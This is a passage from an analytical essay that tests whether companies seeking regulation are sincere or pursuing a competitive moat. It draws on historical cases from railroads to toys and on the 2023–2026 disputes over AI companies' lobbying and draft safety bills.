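The answer also depends on which rivals the investigator counts. A company gives up little by supporting an exemption for start-ups if its only serious competitors are mid-sized firms that still have to comply.

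### The company accepts a substitute without the moat

One test is whether the company will accept a rule that protects the public equally well but gives it no advantage over competitors. For instance, a tax on Sunday alcohol sales might reduce drinking as much as closing the shops. Baptists who cared only about how much people drank could accept the tax, but bootleggers would hate it because the shops would stay open and compete with them.

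Yandle's work suggests which substitutes to offer. He lists several features that should make us suspect a bootlegger: rules that require a particular technology, stricter limits for new plants than for old ones, and clauses that exempt existing firms. Each has a fairly obvious replacement. For example, instead of requiring a technology, the law can set a result and let companies choose how to reach it. Unlike a company that only wants the result, one that owns a patent on the required technology has a reason to resist that change.

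When the two rules protect the public equally well, this is the most direct of the seven tests, because it removes the profit without changing the public benefit. But people often disagree about whether they do. An AI company might oppose an exemption for small developers because it wants to burden them, or because it thinks a company with 30 employees could build something dangerous. The investigator then has to assess that danger herself. A company that names the evidence that would change its mind is more believable than one that gives a new reason for rejecting each alternative.

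A company's acceptance of a substitute can also mislead, because the company can safely praise one that has no chance of becoming law. Its lobbyists' position in the week before the vote is more revealing, because supporting the substitute then might hurt the company.

### Public and private positions match

Executives who call for a rule in speeches while their lobbyists work against it are probably insincere. But private documents are harder to interpret than they seem.

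The political scientists Hacker and Pierson, in *Business Power and Social Policy* (2002), warned that research on business influence often misidentifies what companies want. A company that backs a bill may like it, or may have accepted that it will lose and be trying to limit the damage. Broockman adds that companies may misstate their preferences for other reasons. A company may praise a proposal to gain access to the negotiations, or complain about a bill it likes in the hope of getting more, as a car buyer might complain about the price.

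The history of Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, shows how misleading a private letter can be. Before the November 1964 election, the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) and the US Chamber of Commerce opposed any such programme. After the Democrats won by a landslide, the NAM decided to support a more limited plan from the Republican congressman John Byrnes. In February 1965 M. E. Feary, who worked on employee benefits, wrote to Byrnes listing five features of the plan that industry could strongly support. The political scientist Peter Swenson later cited this letter as evidence that business interests had shifted in favour of public health insurance.

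Broockman disagrees, because all five points compared Byrnes's plan with the president's, not with having no plan. Someone can prefer one plan to another and still want neither. Notes from a NAM meeting in late November 1964 support this reading. They record that supporting Byrnes would at least let members argue for separate financing if Medicare was inevitable.

In *Misrepresented Interests*, Swenson (2018) replied that Feary did not represent the NAM's official position, and that business associations' official positions were a poor guide to what businesses thought anyway. He argues that business was deeply divided and that many large corporations genuinely supported Medicare. Broockman's evidence about the NAM's tactics is strong, but it can't show what every large company wanted. Two scholars with access to archives disagree about this half a century later, so one leaked email is unlikely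 to settle a current case.

Broockman compares what the same people say to different audiences and at different times. Wilbur Mills, the congressman who put together the final Medicare bill, told civic clubs that the programme was necessary but hardly mentioned it to chambers of commerce, even after it had passed. An investigator can likewise compare what a company tells the press, legislators, investors and its own trade association.

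Even a perfect match between a company's public and private positions shows only that it really wants the rule, not why. A bootlegger would sincerely tell his wife that he supports Sunday closing. Likewise, Swenson's claim that business support for Medicare was "genuine" means that companies wanted it, not that they wanted it out of kindness. To learn about motive, an investigator needs private documents in which the company gives its reasons, preferably to people it had no need to impress.

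### The position survives a change of interest

Suppose an AI company is four months behind the leader and supports a law that makes the most capable models wait three months before release. The wait would help it catch up. A year later the company takes the lead, and the same wait would now help its competitors catch up. Self-interest is no longer a good explanation if the company still lobbies for the law, but it becomes a much better one if the company drops its support within weeks.

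When a company's incentives reverse, an investigator has a natural experiment on its motives and can see whether its position on regulation reverses too. Investigators can't arrange such changes, though, and the facts often change along with the incentives. For example, an AI company that stops calling for regulation after building the leading model may have learned from that work that the danger was smaller than it had thought. An investigator can check whether disinterested people who saw the same evidence also changed their minds.

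Companies may also keep an old position because reversing it would be embarrassing, but they will probably put less effort into it. A company that still supports the law on its website but no longer sends anyone to meetings about it has not really passed the test.

A group can change its position without changing its interests or beliefs. Members of the National Association of Manufacturers had the same reasons to dislike Medicare in December 1964 as in October, but they had less chance of stopping it.

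### People with no stake agree

When independent scientists reach the same conclusion as a company, the company had a good reason to reach it, so there is less need to explain its belief by its desire for profit. It is suspicious if nobody without a financial interest shares the company's concern, although the company may know something outsiders do not.

Support from people with no stake in a rule is better evidence that the rule is worth considering than that its corporate supporters are sincere. Baptists had no stake in the liquor trade and sincerely wanted Sunday closing laws, but their support doesn't show whether the bootleggers who also supported the laws were sincere. An insincere company will naturally choose a cause that respectable people already support.

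Independent experts also have to agree on the rule itself. If 80 percent of them think a technology is dangerous but 15 percent favour the licence that a company proposes, the company can truthfully say that most experts share its concern, but not that they support its solution. An investigator should also check that the experts are really independent, because companies' foundations have often funded nonprofits shortly before those nonprofits commented on the same rules as the companies.

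### The company bears costs unilaterally

Companies have at least three commercial reasons to follow a strict standard before any law requires it. Doing so is therefore weaker evidence of conviction than it seems, even though they lose money while their rivals carry on as before. Customers may pay more for a product they consider clean or safe. The company may hope that voluntary action will persuade the government not to regulate, or that its example will persuade the government to make the standard compulsory for everyone.

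In *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, Denicolò (2008) works out when that last strategy is profitable. In the model, two companies can use a dirty technology or a clean one that costs more, and one company is better at using the clean one. The government wants to require the clean technology only if it is fairly cheap, but does not know its cost. If the company with the advantage adopts it voluntarily, the government may conclude that it is cheap enough and require both companies to use it. This raises both companies' costs, but the rival's rise more.

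Denicolò assumes that the company would gain from regulation whether the technology is cheap or expensive. The company would therefore call the technology cheap in either case, so the government ignores such statements and watches what the company does.

In one of Denicolò's numerical examples, a company normally earns $100 million a year and finds the clean technology expensive. If it adopts the technology alone, its profit falls by $44 million a year, to about $56 million. If the government then forces its rival to adopt it too, the company's profit rises to about $127 million, $27 million more than it normally earns. If the company is sure that the rule will follow, it can make the sacrifice for two years and, ignoring interest, recover the lost profit after just over three years of regulation. Until the rule takes effect, the public sees what looks like a company giving up almost half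 its profit for the environment.

A government that understands this can no longer rely on voluntary adoption as a signal. In the outcome Denicolò considers more reasonable, companies that find the technology expensive sometimes imitate those that find it cheap, and the government regulates only some of the time when companies adopt it voluntarily. It sometimes imposes a rule that does more harm than good.

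Denicolò admits that this strategy works only under restrictive conditions. The company needs an advantage in complying, and the government must be undecided and willing to learn from the company's example. He suggests that the oil company Arco and the chemical company DuPont may fit the model. If a company has no such advantage, its voluntary spending is better evidence of sincerity.

The company's next actions can help separate the explanations. A company that wants to prevent regulation will oppose the rule, while both a sincere company and one that wants to trigger regulation will lobby for it. But a company that hoped to trigger regulation has little reason to keep paying once the legislature has rejected the rule. It also has no reason to give its rivals free use of its patents, since that would destroy its advantage. A sincere company might do both if it could afford to.

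### Putting the evidence together

None of these tests is decisive, so an investigator has to combine the results. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way to do it:

new odds that the company is sincere = old odds × (chance of the evidence if it is sincere / chance of the evidence if it is not)

A company's public support for regulation is, on its own, only weak evidence that it is sincere. Suppose an investigator starts with even odds that an AI company is sincere about safety, and the company then publicly supports regulation. She thinks 90 percent of sincere companies would do this, but so would 60 percent of insincere ones, which might want protection from competitors or good publicity. Her odds rise to 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5 to 1, so the probability that the company is sincere rises from 50 to 60 percent.

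Next, the company supports an exemption for its small rivals. The investigator thinks that 70 percent of sincere companies would do so but only 20 percent of insincere ones, because the exemption removes much of the moat. This multiplies the odds by 0.7 / 0.2, or 3.5. The result is

1 × 1.5 × 3.5 = 5.25

or 5.25 to 1, a probability of 84 percent.

The calculation assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that among companies with the same motive, those that support regulation are no more likely than the others to support the exemption. This is probably false, because a company that opposes a rule altogether has little reason to ask for exemptions from it. If every company that supports the exemption also supports regulation, an investigator who knows that a company supports the exemption already knows that it supports regulation, and she must not count that support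 again. The chance of seeing both is then 0.7 for a sincere company and 0.2 for an insincere one, so the odds that the company is sincere are only 3.5 to 1, a probability of 78 percent. For the same reason, she should not count ten speeches on the same theme as ten separate pieces of evidence.

The result is weakened further if newspapers praise companies that stand up for small competitors, because more insincere companies will then do it. If the share of insincere companies that do so rises from 20 to 50 percent, the odds that such a company is sincere fall to 0.7 / 0.5, or 1.4 to 1, a probability of 58 percent. A test also becomes less useful once companies know about it, since they can then do whatever the investigator is looking for.

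Many companies care about both safety and profit, so they fit neither category. Suppose the investigator starts with equal probabilities that a company is sincere, insincere or mixed, and that half of mixed companies would support both the rule and the exemption. If she keeps the original figures for the other two types, and still assumes that only supporters of the rule support the exemption, the company has a 50 percent chance of being sincere, 36 percent of being mixed and 14 percent of being insincere. This is good evidence that the company is not purely insincere, but much weaker evidence that it is purely sincere. She also needs to know how much the company would sacrifice, since a mixed company might give up $5 million for safety but refuse to give up $100 million.

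The starting odds matter too. Someone who begins at four to one against sincerity and accepts the original figures, including their independence, reaches only about 1.3 to 1 in favor, or 57 percent. All these percentages are invented. Nobody has a sample of companies whose motives are known, so nobody can measure how often insincere ones support exemptions. The arithmetic is still useful because people who do it have to state how surprising an act would be from an insincere company. Two people who disagree about a company can then find out whether they disagree about that estimate or about the starting odds.

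### Does motive matter?

Some people think asking about motives is a distraction, because a bill will have the same effects whatever its supporters' reasons. On this view, a legislator should vote for a licensing law that would prevent a disaster at a reasonable cost, even if its sponsor wants to keep out competitors. Good intentions likewise don't justify a law that would only hurt small companies. Arguing about motives can also become an excuse for not reading the bill.

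In an essay on AI, the R Street Institute, an American think tank, accepts that many advocates of AI safety are sincere and that companies may join them out of shared concern. But it says the results are the same as if industry had lobbied for favourable laws directly. The rules tend to burden small firms and newcomers more than established ones.

This goes too far, because sincere and insincere companies will not always ask for the same rule. A sincere dairy owner who learned that the $5,000 kit was just as good would have no reason to insist on the $200,000 system, while an insincere one would keep looking for faults in the kit. Whether the R Street Institute is right about a particular bill depends on details such as exemptions, which a company's motive is likely to affect.

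People who think motive matters point out that there is usually more to decide after a law passes. Suppose a law requires "adequate testing" of AI models and leaves an agency to decide what that means. The agency might approve a $200,000 test that any competent laboratory can run, or a $30 million test that only three companies can afford. The company that supported the law will send its experts to explain which test is better. If it wanted safety, it will probably accept the cheaper test as long as that works, but if it wanted to keep out competitors, it will probably find reasons to require the expensive one.

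The same goes for enforcement. Baptists want the police to close bars that open on Sundays and to look for bootleggers, while bootleggers want only the bars closed. A company that sincerely supports a safety law should accept inspections of its own models as well as its competitors', and it should still want the agency to have enough inspectors after press coverage fades.

The more a law leaves to be decided later, the more its supporters' motives matter. A legislator can mostly ignore her suspicions and judge the text if a bill is short and sets fixed duties and thresholds, but if it gives an agency wide discretion, she has good reason to ask how its supporters will use their influence once it passes. She can also leave less room for that influence by writing the exemptions into the statute and requiring the agency to accept any test that meets a stated standard. That would be wise even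 if she trusts the company's current managers completely, because their successors may want something else.

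## Past cases of companies that asked for regulation

We can check the seven tests of sincerity against older cases, because we now know what the rules did and sometimes what people in the industry wrote in private. The five cases here run from railroads in the 1880s to toys in 2008. In each, a company or industry supported a rule it could expect to gain from, but the public benefited much more from some of these rules than from others.

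### The railroads and the Interstate Commerce Commission

The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 created a federal commission to oversee railroad rates. Most historians used to think that farmers and other shippers had demanded the Act as protection against monopoly and that the railroads had bitterly resisted it. In 1965 the historian Gabriel Kolko argued that the railroads were the most important advocates of federal regulation. *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916* (Harbeson, 1967) summarises Kolko's argument that the railroads could not keep rates and profits stable by themselves, so they welcomed a federal agency that might do it for them. Kolko also argued that they preferred federal regulation to state regulation, which they found more punitive and harder to influence.

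Kolko conceded that the railroads had not started the push for regulation, and that no law could have passed without shippers' support. He thought the railroads could always find enough shippers to back the version they favoured. But Poole and Rosenthal quote Kolko's own statement that by late 1886 both houses of Congress were determined to legislate, and only the form of the law was undecided. If so, the railroads did not cause federal regulation, and anyone who accuses them of capture has to say which parts of the Act they changed.

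The most promising candidate is the clause on short hauls, which generally stopped a railroad from charging more for a short trip than for a longer one over the same line. Railroads competed for traffic between large cities but often had a monopoly in the small towns along the way. Suppose a railroad charges $12 a load for both kinds of trip and carries 1,000 loads on long trips and 2,000 on short ones. If it cuts its long-trip rate to $10 and wins 500 more loads, its revenue from long trips rises by $3,000. But the clause also forces it to cut its short-trip rate to $10, which loses it $4,000, so its total revenue falls by $1,000. The clause could therefore protect railroads from price wars as well as protecting small towns.

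Share prices suggest that the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 helped both the railroads and some of their customers. *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* (Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast) found support for the view that railroads and short-haul shippers both gained, and concluded that the public-interest and private-interest accounts of the Act complement each other. *Using Stock Price Data to Measure the Effects of Regulation* (Prager, 1989) found that railroad shares rose with the passage of the Act and fell when court decisions in the 1890s severely restricted the Interstate Commerce Commission's powers. Share prices reflect what investors expected at the time, so they are better evidence than a list of who had benefited decades later. But they can't show what the railroads did to obtain the Act.

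Richard Olney's 1892 letter to the railroad president Charles E. Perkins does not fit this evidence well. Olney predicted that the Commission would come to share the railroads' view, but he also wrote that the courts had already limited its functions. He argued that it satisfied the public's demand for supervision even though that supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it could become a barrier against more hostile laws. So Olney valued the Commission for its weakness, whereas investors had marked railroad shares down when the courts weakened it.

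The letter, which Carpenter and Moss treat as only a prediction, is also weak evidence for Kolko's view. If Perkins needed persuading not to seek repeal five years after the Act passed, at least one railroad president was unhappy with the Act.

For the next 25 years, Olney's prediction looked wrong. According to Reason's *Back on Track* (1992), the Hepburn Act of 1906 and the Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 revived the Commission after the Supreme Court had drastically limited its powers. In 1910 the railroads asked to raise their rates. Louis Brandeis, who represented the shippers, conceded that the railroads needed more money but opposed the increase, and the Commission refused it in 1911. The Wilson Quarterly's *Killing the Railroads* says the Commission's rulings, together with inflation, cut the average price of moving a ton of freight one mile by nearly 24 percent. Railroads borrowed to make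 up the difference.

That account probably overstates the Commission's role. The fall began in 1897, and Harbeson notes that the Commission had no effective control over rates until 1906. Even so, a captured agency is unlikely to have turned the railroads down when their main opponent agreed that they were short of money.

The Commission may have moved closer to the railroads later, as Huntington argued in 1952, but if so, the railroads gained little from it. Reason describes decades of car shortages, deteriorating track and weak earnings, and says that Congress acted only after seven north-eastern railroads went bankrupt.

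The best test of the railroads' motives in the 1880s would have been to offer them different kinds of regulatory commission. A critique of Kolko at Econlib objects that he treated a commission that only publicised complaints as much the same as one that could set rates. A railroad that accepted the first kind but fought the second wanted the appearance of supervision. The critique also suggests that once railroads crossed the continent, their owners wanted one consistent set of rules, even if it was stricter than the many they already had. That motive is neither public spirit nor a wish for protection from competition.

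### The airlines and the Civil Aeronautics Board

In 1938 the head of the airlines' trade association told Congress that the industry could not survive without a bill to regulate it. By then, airlines had lost about half of the $125 million invested in them. Congress passed the bill, and the agency that became the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) controlled routes and fares for the next forty years. *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2014) notes that a 1934 law had focused on preventing excessive rates, whereas the 1938 law also let the agency set minimum fares.

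Existing airlines kept their routes under a grandfather clause, and the agency never licensed another national airline. An airline that wanted to fly a competitor's route had to show that it would not harm the competitor. In 1958 a single airline had at least 90 percent of the traffic on 23 of the 100 largest routes, and two airlines together had that share on another 57. Kahn writes in *Is it Time to Re‐regulate the Airline Industry?* that in the early 1970s the agency refused for almost six years to hear any application to change routes.

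The CAB had no authority over flights within a single state, so economists could compare the fares it regulated with fares it did not. Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, estimated that regulated fares were as much as 50 to 100 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. Senator Edward Kennedy made such comparisons famous in hearings that year. Bailey, in *Air Transportation Deregulation*, reports that in 1974 a passenger paid $18.75 to fly the 338 miles from San Francisco to Los Angeles on Pacific Southwest Airlines, and $41.67, or 88 percent more per mile, to fly the 399 miles from Boston to Washington on a regulated airline.

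Kennedy's staff checked for innocent explanations. The two routes had similar numbers of passengers, and weather did not add to costs. The airlines' own trade association could account for only about $6 of the $20 to $30 difference on most routes. But Pacific Southwest carried more passengers per plane. It put 158 seats in a Boeing 727 and filled 60 percent of them, or about 95, while American Airlines put in 121 and filled 55 percent, or about 67. If both flights cost the same per mile, American's cost per passenger was 42 percent higher, which explains roughly half of the gap.

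*Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States*, a 1977 report by GAO, Congress's auditor, estimated that fares from 1969 to 1974 were on average 22 to 52 percent above those of less regulated airlines. Passengers could have saved $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year, though GAO warned that these figures were only rough. Planes would also have been more crowded, and there might have been fewer flights.

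The airlines did not get rich. Kahn puts the national airlines' average return on equity in the first half of the 1970s at only 3 percent. They could not compete on price, so they competed by adding flights. Suppose a flight costs $6,000. At a fare of $100 it breaks even with 60 passengers, and at $120 with 50. If the agency raises the fare from $100 to $120 to help the airlines, each has a reason to add flights, and they can keep adding them until the average plane carries 50 people and the extra profit is gone. Borenstein and Rose add that airline workers may have received some of the benefit, with estimates of around 10 to 15 percent of wages.

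The most famous barrier to entry in American regulation kept new companies out but did not stop the existing ones from competing away the extra profits, so an investigator who looked only for high profits would have missed it.

This case comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard, but even here there is no proof that the industry's deliberate action caused the shift. Carpenter and Moss quote Donald Baker, a Justice Department official, who told the Senate in 1975 that agencies with broad discretion had generally used it in favour of the companies they regulated. Baker was a critic generalising about many agencies, and his statement does not show what the airlines did to influence this one.

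Officials also had their own reasons to restrict competition. In the 1930s many policymakers distrusted markets, and they wanted strong airlines for national defence. Bailey thinks the agency wrongly assumed that airlines were like railroads, where a competitor has to build a second track. In 1977 new members of the agency, led by Kahn, began opening routes and fares to competition before Congress changed the law. If the airlines controlled the agency until then, they lost that control when its members changed.

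The airlines asked for protection and the public paid for it, but we do not know whether pressure from the airlines or officials' own convictions kept the market closed for so long.

The substitute test would have worked well in the 1970s. The airlines' most respectable argument was that small towns would lose their flights, and reformers offered to keep subsidising those flights while opening the other routes. Most of the major airlines and their unions still opposed reform. According to the Cato Institute (1977), Albert Casey, president of American Airlines, called the proposals "re-regulation" because even their drafters expected the agency to need a larger staff and budget. He may have been right about the budget, but an airline probably had more reason to fear new competitors.

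The Civil Aeronautics Board had refused to let Federal Express fly larger aircraft, so the company sent several small jets side by side on busy routes. Federal Express and the other cargo airlines campaigned for deregulation, which Congress granted them in 1977, and within about two months Federal Express shares rose from $9.16 to $34.75. Passenger airlines dealt with the same agency but took the opposite side, and both groups acted in line with their own interests.

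The fall in fares after deregulation is weaker evidence than people often suppose. Borenstein and Rose calculate that the average price per mile, adjusted for inflation, fell by 2.1 percent a year in the decade before 1978 and by 2.0 percent a year in the decade after. They prefer to compare actual fares with those the agency's old formula would have produced, and they find that fares in 2011 were about 26 percent lower than the formula would have set.

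### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

In the 1990s Philip Morris joined other cigarette companies in suing to stop the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from regulating tobacco, and they won in the Supreme Court in 2000. Around the same time, Philip Morris began to call for a law giving the FDA that power. It supported the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which became law in June 2009.

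Philip Morris, which sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States, supported the 2009 law that gave the FDA authority over tobacco. Its main rivals, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the law, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". The law restricted advertising, which the best-known brand needs least, and required FDA authorisation for new products while letting those already on sale in February 2007 stay on the market. Reynolds and Lorillard challenged the advertising rules in court, and Philip Morris did not join them. Not everything in the law favoured Philip Morris, though, since companies pay for the FDA's tobacco work in proportion to their market share, and it pays the most.

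Lawsuits had forced the tobacco companies to publish millions of internal documents, which Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone used to study this change of policy in *Understanding Philip Morris's Pursuit of US Government Regulation of Tobacco* (2005). They found that Philip Morris's bad reputation was hurting its share price, political influence and employees' morale. The company hoped regulation would make it look legitimate and responsible, and improve its position in court. The critics were right that it was acting in its own interest, but the documents suggest that its reputation and lawsuits motivated it at least as much as keeping competitors out.

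Major health organisations, including the American Cancer Society and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, also supported the law. The law banned most flavoured cigarettes and required larger health warnings, but it exempted menthol and did not let the FDA ban cigarettes altogether. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 21 percent in 2009 to about 11 percent in the early 2020s. The law does not account for all of this decline, because smoking was already falling, the federal cigarette tax rose sharply in 2009, and many smokers switched to e-cigarettes. Philip Morris's market share did not grow, and by 2023 it was slightly below half.

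If industry influence produced the concessions, this was weak capture at most, because the public was probably better off with the law than without it. Two tests would have identified the company's motive at the time. Its rivals opposed the law, which suggested that it would hurt them more than the company, and the company's private reasons, which McDaniel and Malone published four years before the law passed, differed from its public ones. The support of independent health groups was good evidence that the law was worth passing, but it was not evidence of the company's motive.

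### DuPont and the ozone treaty

DuPont was the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they endangered health, but it spent the next decade opposing most restrictions.

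In September 1986, after British scientists discovered the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, DuPont announced its support for international limits on CFCs. A year later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of the main CFCs roughly in half by the end of the century. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic reductions. Later that month a panel of scientists led by NASA reported that ozone was already declining over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Within days, DuPont said it would stop making CFCs.

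James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont expected to profit from limits on CFCs. CFCs were cheap and many companies could make them, while the substitutes would be more expensive and would reward DuPont's strength in research. Without limits on CFCs, nobody would buy the substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe also say that DuPont had made only limited progress on substitutes by then, so other motives are possible, such as fear of lawsuits or real alarm at the evidence. The US government gave established producers a further advantage by allocating production quotas according to past output. The quotas became valuable as supplies shrank, and Congress taxed the chemicals partly to recover the gain.

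Whatever DuPont's motives, the treaty worked. Every member of the United Nations has ratified it, and a UN scientific assessment in 2023 projected that the ozone layer would recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066. This was not regulatory capture, because policy moved towards the public interest. Opposing the treaty in 1987 because DuPont might profit would have been a serious mistake.

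The tests are less informative about DuPont itself. Its interests and the scientific evidence changed at almost the same time, so either could explain its change of position. Its promise to stop production before any law required it looks like a costly signal, but Denicolò suggests that DuPont may be one of the companies that act first to get a rule imposed on their rivals. Agreement among scientists with no stake in the chemicals was the clearest guide to how to vote.

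### Mattel and the toy safety law

In 2007 Mattel, the largest American toy company, recalled about two million toys because contractors in China had used paint with too much lead. The industry's trade association then asked Congress to require safety testing. The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, which President Bush signed in August 2008, set strict limits on lead and required makers of children's products to have approved laboratories test them.

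Most companies had to pay an independent laboratory to test their products, but the law let a manufacturer use its own laboratory if the regulator was satisfied that management could not interfere with the results. In 2009 the regulator approved laboratories that belonged to Mattel. A company needs a lot of sales to justify a laboratory, so this option was worth little to small manufacturers.

Testing also costs more per toy when the batch is small. If the tests for one toy cost $1,000, they add a fifth of a cent to each of 500,000 dolls but $5 to each of 200 wooden trucks. Makers of handmade toys formed an alliance to protest that the law would put them out of business, although imported toys from large companies had caused the scandal. The regulator postponed much of the testing, and in 2011 Congress relaxed some of the requirements for companies with revenue of $1 million or less, but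 only for products they made in quantities of 7,500 or fewer a year.

In return for these costs, parents got lead limits that applied to every toy, and recalls of toys for lead became much rarer. But large shops had also started to demand tests after the earlier recalls, so the law was not the only cause of the decline.

No archive like the tobacco companies' shows what Mattel's executives hoped to gain. They may have wanted to burden small competitors, but makers of handmade toys were hardly a serious threat to Mattel, so that is a weak explanation on its own. The company had more urgent problems. Parents had stopped trusting toys, especially Mattel's, and a government guarantee of safety could bring customers back. Congress was also likely to pass a law after the recalls, and supporting one may have been the best way to influence it.

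A legislator could have learned more about Mattel's motives in 2008 by proposing the exemption that Congress adopted three years later, which kept the limits on lead but removed some of the cost for small manufacturers. If Mattel had lobbied against it, the charge of self-interest would have been much stronger.

### The cases against the tests

The table gives a judgement on whether each company or industry passed each test, based on evidence an investigator could have found before the dispute ended. A pass counts in favour of sincerity.

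| Test | Railroads | Airlines | Philip Morris | DuPont | Mattel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief predates the interest | Unclear | Unclear | Failed | Failed | Unclear |
| Rule binds its proponent more than its rivals | Unclear | Failed | Failed | Probably failed | Failed |
| Accepts a substitute without the moat | Unclear | Failed | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Public and private positions match | Unclear | Unclear | Failed | Unclear | Unclear |
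| Position survives a change of interest | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| People with no stake agree | Partly | Failed by the 1970s | Passed | Passed | Partly |
| Bears costs unilaterally | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Passed | Unclear |

The most useful test of motive was to compare the burden on the company with the burden on its rivals. This required no private documents and gave a fairly clear answer in four of the five cases. But it could not separate good rules from bad ones, since DuPont probably failed it along with the airlines. A better test of the rules themselves was whether people with no stake agreed with them. Scientists supported the ozone treaty and health groups supported the tobacco law, while economists who studied the airlines mostly concluded that passengers were paying too much. This second test would have been a poor test of motive, because Philip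 Morris passed it.

The substitute test worked in the one case where someone seriously offered a substitute. Private documents settled the question of sincerity only for Philip Morris, after lawsuits that few companies face. The change-of-interest test never gave a clear result, although the split between passenger and cargo airlines came close. DuPont's early exit from CFCs suggests that unilateral sacrifice is an unreliable sign of sincerity.

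None of the five cases clearly involved a sincere company acting against its own interest. We can therefore use them to check whether a test detects self-interest, but not how often it would wrongly flag a sincere company, because even a test that flagged every company would appear to do well on them.

The list also overrepresents cases with a scandal, a quotable letter or an archive of secret documents, because writers remember those. Historians rarely study a company that asked for a sensible rule and got it. Even the famous cases can look weaker when re-examined. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, by Moss and Carpenter, describes the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to open more of the broadcast spectrum, which scholars had long treated as a classic case of capture by established radio stations. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found essentially no evidence that the stations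 had exerted improper influence. The stations would hardly have needed to, because listeners and radio manufacturers wanted the same decision.

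## The charge against AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Historians can judge the older cases partly by what the rules did. It is too early to do that for AI, because Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models by early December 2026 and the state laws are still new. But AI companies have left a good record of what they asked for, including a leaked bill. Some critics say the companies want rules strict enough to shut out rivals, and others say they want rules too weak to restrain anyone. The same company could seek both at different times, so each request has to be judged separately.

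### The requests and the accusations

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability. A month later TIME magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to soften its AI Act. The Act placed its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, and OpenAI had argued in a document it sent to officials in 2022 that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself.

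The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since a licence might have covered only systems more capable than those OpenAI was selling in 2022. But a company gives up little by welcoming rules for the future while resisting rules for its current products. OpenAI later opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the most expensive models. In 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before companies could release powerful models would be disastrous.

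Anthropic became the main target in October 2025. Its co-founder Jack Clark had published an essay saying people should admit AI is frightening. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic and the White House were already at odds over state AI laws, according to Axios' *New AI battle*. The White House had supported a ten-year moratorium on them, which Anthropic opposed, and after the moratorium failed Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53. Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic had turned to a state law only because Congress had not acted, and that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help the whole industry.

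Jeremy Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that the argument resumed in August 2026. On a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic denied it. Amodei wrote that his company tried hard to propose rules that would slow down frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. Sacks replied that a testing agency would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers, and that models would queue for approval while China raced ahead.

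In September, Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wanted developers to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments to help companies limit the pace of progress, and the United States to seek an agreement with China. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. In late November, Amodei outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and powers to slow development when safety requires it. The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Sacks called the plan regulatory capture.

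### The bills that Anthropic helped to write

Between the two essays, Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing privately to lawmakers. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

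Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress had introduced in July. Both would send outside evaluators into AI companies and override state laws such as SB 53. But Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and would not let the Commerce Department set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's opinion or the evaluators'. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim thinks it does better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on the risks of automated AI research.

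In early December Amodei described Anthropic's lobbying in a long post on X. *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), a report by the news site Phoenix (凤凰网), includes the full text in Chinese translation. Amodei wrote that he had personally drafted several alternative designs for SB 1047 and most of a letter proposing amendments. He said Anthropic had also written an early draft of SB 53 that was stronger than the final law. The bill's sponsor used that draft as one of several sources, he said, but then had to compromise until at least one other large AI company would stay neutral. He also claimed that Anthropic played a key role in an Illinois law that he considers the strongest in the country.

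About the leaked draft, Amodei wrote that some congressional offices had asked to see Anthropic's published framework written as a bill. He admitted that the draft overrode too much state law and should not have looked like a finished proposal. He said he had not read it because the company was not making a serious effort to pass it.
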